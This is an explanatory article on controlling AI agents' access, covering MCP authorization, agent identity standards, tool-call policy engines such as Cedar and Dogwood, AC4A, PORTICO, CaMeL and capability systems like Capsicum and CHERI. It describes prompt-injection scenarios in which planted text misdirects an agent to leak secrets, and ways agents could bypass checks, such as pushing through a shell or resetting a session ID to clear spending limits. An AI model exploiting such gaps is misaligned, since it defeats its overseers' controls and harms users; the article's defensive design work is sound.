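An MCP server must not accept tokens meant for other services, so a malicious server can't reuse Dana's MCP token elsewhere. A server also must not pass on the token it received, so one that connects to GitHub needs a separate GitHub token. The July list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026) adds a similar rule for the harness, which must not identify itself to one authorization server with the credentials it uses at another.

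The rules for choosing scopes are looser. If the server doesn't name the scopes it needs, the harness should request every scope in the server's published list. The specification intends this list to contain only the minimum for basic use, but the server's developers write it. When the harness asks for more access, it includes the scopes it requested before, so that earlier operations keep working. An agent's access can therefore grow through a long session, and nothing in this process removes scopes the agent has finished with. Silverlock would set a maximum for each task and refuse any request for more, even if the user would approve it.

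Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) argues that this system determines whether a user may use a server, but not whether a particular operation, prompted by a particular piece of text, should have access to a particular resource. Semgrep, which sells security tools, somewhat understates what scopes can do, since `files:read` does rule out writing. But its main point is right, because a token for Dana's mail server works the same whether the request came from her or from a sentence in a message. Silverlock agrees that MCP authorization leaves policy for individual tools and their arguments to the harness or the server.

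Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that a typical MCP connection involves more than a user and an application, and may cross several organizations. Each organization has to configure its part correctly. MCP also builds on OAuth 2.1, an unfinished revision of OAuth that collects current security advice. *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* lists version 15, from early 2026, as a draft.

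### Standards for agents

The IETF has not finished a standard for agent authorization, but one proposal, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), has moved forward. It treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running program with its own identity, and combines existing standards instead of inventing a protocol. Each agent gets one identifier and short-lived credentials tied to it. Where an older service can't use those credentials, the agent exchanges them for something the service accepts. The draft calls static API keys, which stay the same until somebody replaces them, an "antipattern" because they don't prove who is using them and are hard to replace. It also forbids giving the model access to any credential, so that planted text can't make the model reveal one.

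The IETF's working group on workload identity has adopted this proposal, which means the group has agreed to work on the document, though it may still change a great deal. The group's version, `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`, had replaced the July text by 9 September 2026, according to the record for Kasselman and colleagues.

Other proposals remain individual drafts. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) also combines existing OAuth extensions, but adds evidence of what the user agreed to and covers delegation through several agents. AAuth, which Silverlock discusses, is a new protocol with its own identities for agents and permissions for tools. Using existing standards should make adoption easier, since companies already run OAuth servers, but access control still depends on the permissions each service offers.

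NIST's work is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict the actions it will need. They proposed studying agents inside companies first and agents from untrusted outsiders later. The paper drew more than 600 responses.

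NIST published ten design principles for AI agent identity and authorization on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that, under these principles, each agent should have an identity separate from its user's and only minimal, temporary and revocable access. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. It plans demonstrations and then a practice guide. Until then, companies deploying agents have principles to follow but no tested design from NIST.

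### The pull request

Dana could combine these methods to give her agent nearly the access that the example task requires. A proxy outside the sandbox would allow connections to the documentation site and GitHub, and decrypt only the traffic to GitHub. It would hold a fine-grained token for the project's repository, substitute that token for the agent's placeholder, and remove any other credential. One rule would allow pushes to the agent's branch and refuse all other pushes. Another would let the agent open a pull request but not merge it.

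She would have to write the Git rules herself or find a product that includes them. A misdirected agent could still leak data through the operations she has approved. If the repository is public, anyone can read a password that the agent has copied into the pull request's description. The proxy can read the description too, but it can't reliably tell whether it contains a secret. Silverlock accepts a similar limit in his design, which cannot prevent leaks through an approved destination that an attacker has compromised or through an overly permissive output format.

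## Checking each tool call, web action and data flow

People think of a computer task as actions on familiar things, such as refunding an order or moving a meeting. The kernel handles the same task as operations on files and connections. Even a proxy that decrypts traffic needs special code to find the refund amount in a request.

The harness usually has this information already. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and a set of labelled arguments, for example `process_refund` with an amount of 480. A policy check between the agent and the tool can compare these with written rules before the tool runs.

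### A rule for one tool call

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers such a check as part of AgentCore, its platform for running agents. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that engineers must treat the model as an untrusted actor, so the check runs outside it.

1. The model proposes a tool call, and the harness sends it to a gateway, a server that stands between agents and tools.
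2. A policy engine compares the caller, the tool and the arguments with the rules.
3. If at least one rule permits the call and none forbids it, the gateway forwards the call to the tool.
4. Otherwise the gateway refuses, and the tool never receives the call.

AWS's rules use a language called Cedar. Brooker (2026), an AWS engineer, gives the example of a rule that lets one agent issue refunds only for amounts below 500. If Dana's agent had a tool named `push_branch`, a Cedar rule for it might look like this:

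```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"push_branch",
  resource
)
when {
  context.input.repository == "dana/parser" &&
  context.input.branch == "fix-failing-test"
};
```

The rule takes only a few lines, because the tool's developer has already made the branch a separate argument.

The check works only if the tool does what its arguments describe. If `push_branch` had a bug that made it push every branch, the policy engine would still approve the call. The rule also doesn't help if the agent can push another way, such as through a shell with a stored credential. Some arguments also reveal very little. A shell tool's argument is the text of a command, and `make test` doesn't show what the tests will do.

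Progent, a research system, applies the same idea inside the harness. Developers write JSON rules that allow a tool, forbid it or allow it only with certain arguments. For example, a rule can let an email tool write only to listed recipients. Developers don't have to change the tools. Sharma and Grossman (2026) object in *AC4A* that each rule covers only one tool. If an agent can reach the same mailbox through two tools and a web page, someone has to write the restriction three times.

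### AC4A's permissions for services and web pages

AC4A attaches permissions to the resource the user wants to protect, and applies them however the agent tries to reach it. Each permission pairs a resource with an action. For example, `Year(2026)::Month(June)` with the action `read` lets an agent read calendar entries for June 2026 but not change them. Resources form a tree, so permission for a year covers all its months. A question mark stands for any value, so `Year(?)::Month(January)` means every January.

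AC4A has no built-in definition of a month, so each application has to supply the resource tree, the list of actions, a function that works out which permissions a call needs, and a function that subtracts one resource from another. For example, if an agent has permission to read June's events and asks for all events from 15 June to 15 July, subtracting June leaves 1 to 15 July, which the permission doesn't cover.

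1. AC4A intercepts the call and passes its arguments to the calendar's permission function. If the calendar works in whole months, the function returns June and July, both with the action `read`.
2. AC4A starts with everything the call needs and subtracts each `read` permission the agent holds. Subtracting June leaves July.
3. Something is left over, so AC4A refuses the call. It would allow the call only if nothing remained for any of the actions involved.
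4. The dashboard shows the user what was left, in this case July, as a guide to which permission to add.

The subtraction function doesn't have to be exact, but it must never subtract something that the user hasn't granted. If it leaves too much, AC4A blocks some legitimate calls but gives the agent no extra access.

For web pages, AC4A uses a configuration file that links parts of the page to resources and actions. The file for Outlook's web calendar links the calendar grid to the month it displays, which AC4A reads from the page each time, and links the "Save" button to `write`. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A puts a dark box over every part the agent has no permission for. Parts that the file doesn't mention stay visible. This is practical because most headings and menus need no protection, but it is the opposite of a fail-safe default, so a new panel that displays private entries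 would be open to the agent until somebody updated the file.

Sharma and Grossman evaluated AC4A with two case studies. In one, AC4A protects the game history in a tic-tac-toe program. In the other, an agent books a flight using a calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. The table lists the main results for the agent that calls services directly.

| Permissions the agent holds | What it attempts | Result |
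|---|---|---|
| None | Read the calendar for June 2026 | Refused |
| Read June 2026 | Read June | Allowed |
| Read June 2026 | Read July | Refused |
| Read June 2026 | Add an event on 29 June | Refused |
| Read all flights | Book flight DL 1847 | Refused |
| Read all flights, book DL 1847 | Book DL 1847 | Allowed |
| Read all flights, book DL 1847 | Read the credit card | Refused |

A second agent, which worked through a browser, faced the same limits on the real Outlook and Expedia pages. These results show that one set of permissions can govern both kinds of agent. However, Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests deliberately and created the permissions by hand. They didn't measure how often an agent finishes ordinary work under limits that somebody chose beforehand, so the results don't show how much AC4A lowers task success.

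The AC4A paper describes maintaining the permission functions and configuration files as the most significant practical problem. Outsiders can write a configuration file for a website, as they did for Outlook without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the site can break the file. AC4A also has no way to check that a permission function is correct. If the calendar's function lists only January for a call that also returns half of February, the agent gets the February data too. An agent with access to this week's calendar can sometimes infer next week's meetings, because an entry may be marked as weekly. AC4A also cannot easily express a purchase limit of 200 dollars, which a Cedar rule handles in one comparison.

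ceLLMate, another research prototype for browser agents, checks the requests that the browser sends instead of the parts of the page. This has an advantage for actions, because a button and a keyboard shortcut that do the same thing normally lead to the same request, whereas a box over the button may not stop the shortcut. ceLLMate runs as a browser extension and uses a map of each website to translate requests into actions such as "delete event". Websites can keep their pages unchanged, but somebody has to write the map and keep it current. Blocking requests also can't hide one private entry on a page that the agent is allowed to load.

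### Rules that depend on earlier actions

A Cedar rule gives the same result for the same request regardless of what the agent did before, so Cedar can't express the kind of rule that Lu and colleagues proposed, such as allowing network access only until the agent reads a sensitive file. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes Dogwood, an AWS language that accepts every Cedar rule and adds conditions on past events.

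Dogwood works from a history of events. The policy engine records a `request` event when it authorizes a call, a `response` event when the tool succeeds, and an `error` event when the engine refuses the call or the tool fails. Each event includes the call's arguments, and a `response` event also includes the tool's output. A rule can search this history within a time window. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives sample rules for a tool that transfers money.

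| Rule | Allowed | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may pay only an account that it looked up in the past hour | Look up account A, then pay A | Look up account A, then pay B |
| Each approval covers one transfer | Approve, then transfer | Approve, transfer, then transfer again |
| Transfers within five minutes must total less than 3,000 | Two transfers of 1,000 | A third transfer of 1,000 |

The approval example uses an ordinary balance lookup as the approval. The agent can do that lookup itself, so a company copying the pattern would need an approval tool that a person controls.

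Brooker suggests a rule that lets an agent run `git push` only after the tests pass. This is less simple than it sounds. If the rule asks only whether the tests passed in the last hour, the agent can run them, change the code and push the untested version. Dana could instead have the test tool report which commit it tested, and have `push_branch` take the commit as an argument. The rule would then require the two to match, in the same way as the account lookup:

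```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"push_branch",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"run_tests"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    output.passed: true,
    output.commit: context.input.commit
  }
}
when {
  context.input.repository == "dana/parser" &&
  context.input.branch == "fix-failing-test"
};
```

This rule has to replace the earlier one. A call needs only one rule that permits it, so if both were in force, the earlier rule would still permit an untested push.

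Agents often make several calls at once, and a rule that limits their total can also fail in this case. InfoQ retells AWS's example of a $5,000 limit and three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 each. If the rule adds up `response` events, all three go through because no transfer has finished when the rule is checked. Adding up `request` events instead blocks the third.

According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, AgentCore keeps a separate history for each session, and rules can use at most the last 24 hours of it. The caller supplies the session's ID, and a new ID starts an empty history, so an agent that could choose its own ID could reset a spending limit at any time. AWS warns that its sample limit on the number of calls is not a security control against a determined caller. The harness has to set the ID and keep the model from changing it, or the company needs a separate limit at the payment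 service.

Existing tools need few changes, because Dogwood can generate its list of actions from the descriptions that MCP servers already publish. Companies that run Dogwood themselves have more work to do, because they need trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage for a log that may contain sensitive data. AWS released its basic interpreter for testing the language and doesn't recommend it for production.

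History-dependent rules also lose one of Cedar's strengths, which is that analysis software can prove facts about a set of rules, for instance that no combination of them permits a refund above a certain amount. AWS made Dogwood a separate language because these tools didn't support conditions about the past when it was released. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a newer service that uses mathematical logic to find conflicting rules and shows which recorded calls a proposed rule would block. Testing a rule on old calls is weaker than a proof, because the next agent may do something no earlier one did.

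### Four checkpoints in Strands Box

A gateway can check only the calls that pass through it. AWS's Strands Box, an open-source sandbox in developer preview, is meant to close the other routes. It confines the agent with Seatbelt and currently runs only on Macs with Apple silicon. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* quotes Brooker as saying the sandbox exists to guarantee that "the policy layer is the only way out of the box."

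The agent's actions go through four checkpoints:

- a shell interpreter, for commands
- a Python interpreter, for Python code
- a broker, for calls to MCP servers
- a gateway, for network traffic, which also substitutes real credentials for placeholders

All four checkpoints get decisions from the same Dogwood engine and write to one shared history. The shared history matters because an agent can often do the same thing in several ways. For example, a rule can block web requests after the agent reads a folder of customer data, whether it used a shell command or a Python script. With separate histories, the agent could read the folder in Python and send the contents from the shell without triggering the rule.

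A refusal can also help the agent continue. In AWS's demonstration, an agent may post to the messaging service Slack up to three times in ten minutes. A fourth attempt returns an error that names the rule, so the agent can wait instead of looking for another way to post. AWS has published no figures on how often agents complete their tasks under these restrictions.

The shared history leaves out the agent's reads and writes of files that users grant directly in a settings file, `box.toml`. Seatbelt enforces those grants, but the reads and writes bypass the policy engine. A rule that cuts off the network after the agent reads a password file would therefore never take effect if the password file were in a directly granted folder. AWS advises against granting such files directly, so that the agent has to reach them through the interpreters.

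That advice is harder to follow for a software project. A compiler is an ordinary program that opens files through the kernel, so Dana would probably have to give it direct access to the project folder. The policy engine would then miss any password in that folder and every edit to the code. Her rule about tested commits would still work, because it depends on the test tool's report, not a record of edits.

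### Removing access after each part of a task

Permissions in AC4A last until somebody removes them. If a user lets an agent change one meeting on a certain date, the agent can later delete another meeting on that date. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this problem in coding agents and proposes PORTICO, a monitor that withdraws access once the agent has finished the part of the task that needed it.

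PORTICO requires a written contract for each task. The contract lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, which events end that extra access, and what it may never do. In the paper's running example, the agent has to pass a timeout setting from one file of a program to another.

1. At the start, the agent can use `src/api.py`, the test for that file and the command that runs the test.
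2. It tries to read some packaging notes. PORTICO refuses, because the contract never allows this.
3. It asks for `src/serialization.py`. The contract lists this file as available on request, so PORTICO issues one handle for reading it and another for writing it. A handle is a temporary reference that works only for that file, that action and that period of access.
4. The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
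5. The tests pass. PORTICO takes this as the end of the work on that file and removes the handles from the agent's list of options.
6. The agent tries the old handle again, and PORTICO refuses before anything happens to the file.

The model can't extend its access by explaining why it needs the file. A new grant requires a fresh event from a source that PORTICO trusts, such as a person's approval. Santos-Grueiro formally states the rule that the agent can't use a permission again once PORTICO has processed the end of its grant. If *c* is the first turn after that processing, and *V<sub>t</sub>* is the set of permissions the agent can use at turn *t*, then a permission *α* from the ended grant must satisfy *α* ∉ *V<sub>t</sub>* for every *t* ≥ *c*. If the agent later gets access to the same file, that access counts as a new permission with a new handle.

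To test the effect of revocation alone, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same access at the same moments but never revoked it. The two completed tasks equally well. After the access should have ended, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse it, and the other version allowed all ten. In a separate test of outdated write permissions, PORTICO blocked all six forbidden writes, and the other version allowed them all.

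The design nearly guarantees those differences, since a system that never revokes access will accept its reuse. Revocation did not reduce task success in these tests, which is more informative. PORTICO's option to request more access also let agents complete legitimate work that a fixed, narrow list had blocked. These tests don't show how often agents misuse leftover permissions in everyday work.

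Another small experiment kept the enforcement the same but let the model propose a wider range of actions. Neither version carried out a forbidden action, but blocked proposals over four episodes rose from 67 to 84. Showing an agent only the options it can currently use may prevent some wasted attempts.

To adopt PORTICO, a developer has to route every tool through the monitor and describe each tool's possible effects in a catalogue. The shell is again the difficult case, because one command can affect many files. Revoking access to a file also doesn't remove what the agent has already read from it, so a password would stay in the agent's conversation. If access ends while a tool call is under way, the change will still go through unless PORTICO checks the handle again just before the call takes effect.

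### Tracking where data came from in CaMeL

A rule about a tool's arguments usually doesn't check where their values came from. Suppose Dana asks an agent to email her test log to the library's maintainer, whose address is on the documentation site. An attacker who can edit that page could replace the address with his own. The agent would then make the kind of call Dana wanted, but it would send her log to the attacker.

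*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes CaMeL, which separates the choice of steps from the data those steps handle. Sharma and Grossman summarize it as two models plus tracking of untrusted data. CaMeL would handle Dana's request roughly as follows.

1. A planning model receives her request and the list of tools, but nothing from the web. It writes a short program that fetches the page, finds the maintainer's address and sends the log there.
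2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the page without showing it to the planning model.
3. The program gives the page to another model, which has no tools and can return only an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches labels to each value. The address is labelled as coming from the documentation site, and the log as readable only by Dana's team. Anything computed from a labelled value inherits its labels.
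5. Before the email goes out, a policy compares the labels. The recipient is not among the log's permitted readers, so the interpreter stops and can ask Dana.

If the page also contained an instruction to upload her private key, nothing would come of it. The model that reads the page has no tools, and the program has no upload step. (The paper calls its labels capabilities, but they are notes about a piece of data, not capabilities in Hardy's sense.)

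The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as answering email and making payments while exposed to planted text meant to misdirect them. In the paper's revised version, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84 percent for an agent without the defence. That loss is fairly small, but a model can plan most of AgentDojo's tasks in advance.

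To fix Dana's failing test, an agent has to run the test, read the error, open the files it mentions and decide what to change, and each step depends on what the agent has just read. A program written in advance could pass the error to a model without tools and receive a proposed change, but it would be hard to write the program to handle every possible error. If the planning model could read the test output instead, text planted there could influence the plan.

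CaMeL also can't tell whether data is true, so a summary made misleading by text planted in a web page will still carry the correct label. Information can also leak through behaviour, for example when the number of web requests depends on a secret value. CaMeL can use ordinary models and tools, but its interpreter replaces much of the harness, and someone has to label each tool's output with its permitted readers and write the policies that use those labels.

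Later systems make the separation in different ways. ACE produces an abstract plan, then fills in the concrete tools. Before running the finished plan, it verifies that data will flow only where the rules allow. FIDES labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness. It can hide an untrusted value from the model or let the model inspect it when the task requires. This suits tasks like Dana's better than a plan fixed at the start.

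### The added trusted code

These designs all enlarge the trusted computing base. Strands Box has to interpret shell commands, Python code and several network protocols correctly to apply rules about them, whereas a kernel sandbox only has to recognize attempts to open a file or make a connection. Such complex checks may create more weaknesses than they remove.

Brooker concedes much of this in a statement quoted by Help Net Security. He says that "more code means more opportunity for bugs", and that a bug here could let an agent get around the policy. AWS responds that it wrote the code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and tested it extensively, partly with large numbers of malformed inputs. But Rust doesn't prevent logical mistakes, such as an interpreter misreading an unusual command and recording the wrong action in the history.

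A bug in the added code does less harm if a simpler limit remains underneath it. If the shell interpreter in Strands Box has a bug, Seatbelt should still keep the agent away from files outside the box. The network gateway has less protection beneath it because it must let some traffic out, so a bug there could send data to the wrong place. AC4A's core algorithm is short, but its decisions depend on functions from every application. Different people write these functions, and nobody is obliged to check them all.

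Developers can reduce the amount of complex code by giving agents narrower tools. A rule for `push_branch` needs to compare only a few arguments, whereas a rule for the same push through a general shell has to account for aliases, scripts and every other way of starting Git. The narrow tool can do only what its developer planned for, which is acceptable for refunds and pull requests but not for the open-ended commands that make up most of a coding agent's work.

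## Replacing user-wide authority with capabilities

Policy checks and sandboxes both start with a program that could use all of its user's access, then restrict it. Engineers who hold the fourth view object that this ambient authority remains, so somebody has to find every route by which a program could use it, and any route they miss stays open. For example, Codex's default profile leaves Dana's private key readable, and local MCP servers run outside Cowork's virtual machine.

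*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found missed routes of this kind in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Each program checked paths in its file tool, so a write that the file tool refused could go through the shell. Sub-agents, which an agent starts to do part of its work, inherited their parent's permissions. A kernel sandbox around the shell can close the first gap, but it puts the whole agent inside one boundary. Li and colleagues argue that the parts of an agent also need protection from each other. They compared current agents with a textbook list of 116 operating-system mechanisms and found that only 11 worked in essentially the same way and 65 were missing, most of them protections. Experiments support 25 of these verdicts, and most of the others rest on documentation and design analysis.

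A second argument, from *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is that system calls such as `open`, `connect` and `execve` are neutral individually, but a program that can combine them can do far more than its user intended.

The proposed remedy is to start every program with no access and give it a capability, an unforgeable reference with stated rights, for each thing it needs. If Dana forgets about her private key when she sets up the agent's access, the agent has no reference to the key and can't open it. A capability system applies this default to each program, rather than to one large environment as a virtual machine does. The compiler, the test runner and a sub-agent can therefore each hold different references.

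### Passing references through the example task

Dana could start her agent on such a system without writing a list of paths. She would choose the project folder in a powerbox, a file dialog that runs outside the agent and can reach all her files. The powerbox would then give the agent a capability to that folder. Dana wouldn't have to answer a separate permission question, because her choice both identifies the folder and grants access to it.

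The agent might begin with these capabilities:

| Capability to | Rights |
|---|---|
| The project folder | Read and write |
| The compiler, test runner and installed libraries | Read and run |
| The documentation site | Fetch pages |
| The branch `fix-failing-test` | Push, and open one pull request |

Passing a capability to another program is called delegation. A program can also attenuate a capability by passing on a weaker version, for example one that can read a folder but not write to it.

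1. The agent starts a sub-agent to read the documentation and gives it only the capability to that site. Text planted there could mislead the sub-agent, but the sub-agent has no project files to leak.
2. The sub-agent returns a summary, and the agent edits the code.
3. The agent starts the test runner with the compiler, a read-only version of the project and an empty folder for temporary files. The tests have no network access, even though the agent does.
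4. The agent pushes its commit and opens the pull request.
5. The harness revokes the branch capability, and any later push fails.

The summary in step 2 is a weak point because it could carry planted text from the sub-agent to the agent, which can write to the project. Capabilities control what each agent can access, so an engineer who also wants to control the influence of untrusted text needs something like CaMeL's labels.

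Step 5 requires the harness to give the agent a forwarder at the start, as Miller and colleagues suggested, and switch it off later. A simple forwarder may not be enough for a folder. If the agent has used it to get direct references to files, those references keep working after the forwarder is switched off. A membrane also wraps every reference that passes through it, so the harness can cancel them all at once.

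The branch capability needs extra code because GitHub doesn't issue references to single branches. A small trusted program would have to hold Dana's token and offer the agent only narrow tools such as `push_branch`. Capabilities on the laptop still require this service-specific code, but they ensure that the agent has no other way to use the token.

### KeyKOS, EROS and seL4

Engineers have built complete operating systems on these principles. KeyKOS grew out of work that Hardy and his colleagues began at Tymshare in the 1970s, and it ran on IBM mainframes from the early 1980s. It regularly saved a consistent copy of the whole system, including every program's capabilities. A program without ambient authority can't reopen its files by name after a crash, so KeyKOS restored the references the program had held at the last save.

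EROS, which Shapiro, Smith and Farber presented in 1999, brought a similar design to ordinary PCs. Earlier capability machines had a reputation for being slow, but the EROS team showed that many basic operations could run about as fast as on Linux. Neither system attracted much software, so speed was not the only obstacle.

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it handles only basic jobs such as memory, scheduling and communication between programs. File systems and most device drivers run as ordinary processes, each with its own capabilities. In 2009 its developers published a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code, about 8,700 lines, does what its formal specification requires. Later proofs covered the compiled code on some processors, and showed that a correctly configured system prevents programs from changing or reading data without the necessary capabilities. These proofs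 would answer some questions about Dana's agent but not others.

| Question | What the proofs establish |
|---|---|
| Can a bug in the kernel's C code give the agent access to another program's memory? | No, for the processors and settings that the proofs cover |
| Can a hardware fault or a mistake in the start-up code break the isolation? | The proofs assume that these parts work |
| Can the agent infer a secret by timing other programs? | Not covered |
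| Can a bug in the file system return the wrong file? | Not covered, because the file system is outside the kernel |
| Did the harness give the agent too much access? | Not covered |

The last row shows why any proof about a kernel has limited value. seL4 can correctly enforce a grant that Dana should never have made, and it does not control what a model does within the access it has been granted.

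Existing development tools are also built for Linux, macOS or Windows. The easiest way to run them on seL4 is in a virtual machine with its own copy of Linux. seL4's verified kernel would make the boundary around that machine more trustworthy, but programs inside would again have all of their Linux user's access.

### Capsicum's file descriptors

Hybrid designs try to add capabilities without giving up existing software. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and Kennaway, 2010) extends Unix, where a file descriptor already behaves almost like a capability. It lets a program limit a descriptor to particular operations, such as reading. It also adds capability mode, in which a process can no longer look things up by system-wide names, including file paths, process numbers and network addresses.

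A program first opens what it needs, then enters capability mode. In FreeBSD's current version, a program that should only read Dana's project could do this:

```c
int project = open("/home/dana/parser", O_RDONLY | O_DIRECTORY);

cap_rights_t rights;
cap_rights_init(&rights, CAP_LOOKUP, CAP_READ);
cap_rights_limit(project, &rights);

cap_enter();

openat(project, "src/main.c", O_RDONLY);         /* works */
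openat(project, "src/main.c", O_WRONLY);         /* fails */
open("/home/dana/.ssh/id_ed25519", O_RDONLY);    /* fails */
```

After `cap_enter()`, the process can open files only relative to a directory descriptor it holds, and the kernel stops it from using `..` to get outside that directory. Neither the process nor its children can leave capability mode. It can still receive new descriptors from another process, so a powerbox could later give it access to another file. Help Net Security's *Capsicum* lists a library for connecting sandboxed programs to such helpers.

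Watson and colleagues compared Capsicum with the other ways of sandboxing Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based. They counted the lines of code or policy each mechanism required.

| System | Mechanism | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | ACLs and security identifiers | 22,350 |
| Linux | seccomp | 11,301 |
| Linux | `chroot`, which gives a process a different top-level folder | 605 |
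| Mac OS X | Seatbelt | 560 |
| Linux | SELinux | 200 |
| FreeBSD | Capsicum | 100 |

The mechanisms behind these figures don't provide equal protection. For instance, `chroot` restricts access to files but not to the network. The figure for seccomp is also out of date. In 2010 a process under seccomp could do little more than read and write files that were already open, so Chromium needed a lot of code to pass other requests to a helper. Linux added programmable filters to seccomp in 2012. Capsicum's figure is low partly because Google had already moved Chromium's riskiest work, displaying web pages, into separate processes.

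Watson and colleagues sandboxed `tcpdump`, a tool that displays network traffic, with about ten lines of code. The compression program `gzip` took a constant 2.4 milliseconds longer in a sandbox, and most calls that used capabilities were a few percent slower than their ordinary equivalents.

These changes were small because the programmers knew what each program would open and could put `cap_enter()` after the code that opened it. An unmodified compiler is harder to confine because it opens source files and libraries by path as it runs, and every such call fails in capability mode. A compatibility library can intercept these calls and look up the path in folders that the harness opened beforehand, but this doesn't work for every program. The agent would also need such a library for each new tool the model runs.

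Dana would also have to use FreeBSD, which has included Capsicum by default since 2014. A Google engineer offered a Linux version that year, but the kernel's developers never adopted it. Linux later added `openat2()`, a call that can block file paths from leading outside a given folder. Each program chooses whether to use that restriction, so it helps a careful program avoid mistakes but doesn't confine a hostile one.

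### CHERI's pointers

CHERI, which the University of Cambridge and SRI International began developing in 2010, applies capabilities to a program's memory. Programs find data in memory through pointers, which on most computers are just numbers. A faulty C program can calculate the wrong number and overwrite something unrelated, and attackers often exploit such mistakes to take control of a program. A CHERI processor replaces the number with a capability, which has four main parts:

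- the address, as in an ordinary pointer
- bounds, which mark the start and end of the memory that the pointer may reach
- permissions, such as reading, writing or running code
- a tag, a single bit that the hardware stores separately to show that the capability is genuine

Suppose a harness stores a downloaded page in a 4,000-byte block. The pointer's bounds cover only that block, so if a bug makes the program write to the byte just past the end, the processor blocks the write. A program can shrink a pointer's bounds or remove permissions before passing it to a library, but no instruction lets the library widen the bounds or restore the permissions. If the library tries to forge a pointer by writing over one as ordinary data, the processor clears the tag and won't accept the result as a pointer.

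Most C and C++ code needs few changes. Watson, Laurie and Richardson reported in 2021 that they had adapted about six million lines of desktop software in three months by changing roughly 1,600 of them, or 0.026 percent. Some code is harder to adapt, such as memory managers and language runtimes, which often treat pointers as numbers. The figure covers only memory protection. Dividing a program into isolated compartments takes more design work, since somebody has to decide what each part may access.

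CHERI pointers are twice as large as ordinary 64-bit pointers, so programs with many pointers use more memory. The first full-size test was Morello, a prototype processor that Arm began distributing to researchers in 2022. Engineers from Cambridge and Arm estimated that an optimized design would run a set of standard benchmarks roughly 2 to 3 percent slower. The prototype slowed some programs by more than that.

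CHERI has started to reach the market through chips for embedded devices. In 2023, Codasip began offering a CHERI processor design for other companies to license, and SCI Semiconductor announced a line of microcontrollers the following year. In 2026, Dana still can't buy a mainstream laptop with a CHERI processor.

Even if she could, CHERI alone would not keep the agent away from her private key. The path a program passes to `open()` is ordinary text in memory that the program may use, and the kernel still decides whether to open the file by checking Dana's user ID. Her GitHub token is also just text, and GitHub can't check whether the program that sent it held a valid pointer. An agent that follows a planted instruction can use the access it already has, so it doesn't need a memory bug.

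CHERI could strengthen the software that enforces other limits, such as a kernel, hypervisor or proxy, by making many memory errors in it much harder to exploit. In a harness with separate compartments, it could stop the code that reads web pages from accessing the memory that holds a token. CheriBSD, a version of FreeBSD for CHERI processors, also includes Capsicum, so one system can limit access to both memory and files.

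### WebAssembly and WASI

WebAssembly provides a similar separation in software. Compilers can translate languages such as C and Rust into this portable instruction format, which was originally designed for web browsers. A WebAssembly program, or module, can do calculations and use its own memory. For everything else, it has to call functions supplied by the program that runs it, called the host. If the host supplies no function for opening files, the module can't open any.

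The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a standard set of these functions. Its file functions descend from Capsicum through a project called CloudABI. The host opens some folders in advance and passes the module a handle to each, and the module can open only files inside those folders. WASI 0.2, released in January 2024, divides the functions into separate interfaces for files, clocks, network connections and web requests. A host can leave out an interface or replace it with a narrower version. For Dana's agent, the host could supply a web function that reaches only the documentation site.

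This would help against OpenAI's example of an agent that alters a code formatter. If Dana's formatter were a WebAssembly module and her editor gave it only the text of the current file, an altered copy could damage that file but couldn't read her private key or contact a server.

WASI is more practical for an agent's individual tools and small scripts than for a whole development environment like the one Dana's project needs. Developers have to recompile each tool for WebAssembly. WASI also has no standard function for starting another process, so a test runner that launches a compiler fails, as does anything that depends on a shell. Python can run on WASI, but packages that contain compiled code need their own WebAssembly versions. The runtime also becomes part of the trusted computing base, and researchers have found bugs in popular runtimes that could let a module reach memory outside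 its own.

### Operating systems for agents

Some researchers propose putting a new layer between agents and the operating system. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) presents a working program, while *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and the AgenticOS paper mainly describe designs.

| | What exists | What its developers tested | What runs underneath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent libOS | A prototype in Python | 33 scripted tasks and 42 runs with a real model | The computer's usual operating system |
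| AgentKernel | An architecture | No published measurements of speed or security | Linux, for the strictest limits |
| AgenticOS | A conceptual design | Nothing yet | A proposed small kernel of its own |

#### Agent libOS

Agent libOS separates the tools that a model can see from the actions it is allowed to take. An agent may write itself a new tool or load a package of instructions, but this adds nothing to its access to existing files and services. For each action, the runtime checks that

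- the agent's process is still active
- the process has a capability that covers the action
- the action falls within any limit set for the task
- a rule or a person approves it
- enough of the budget remains, for example for model calls or data transfers

All of these conditions must hold, so Dana's approval can't make up for a missing capability. If the action would send data, a separate check compares the data's labels with what the recipient may receive. An agent can pass a child the same capabilities or weaker ones. Restoring a saved session doesn't bring back permissions that somebody has since revoked, an easy mistake for a system that saves its whole state.

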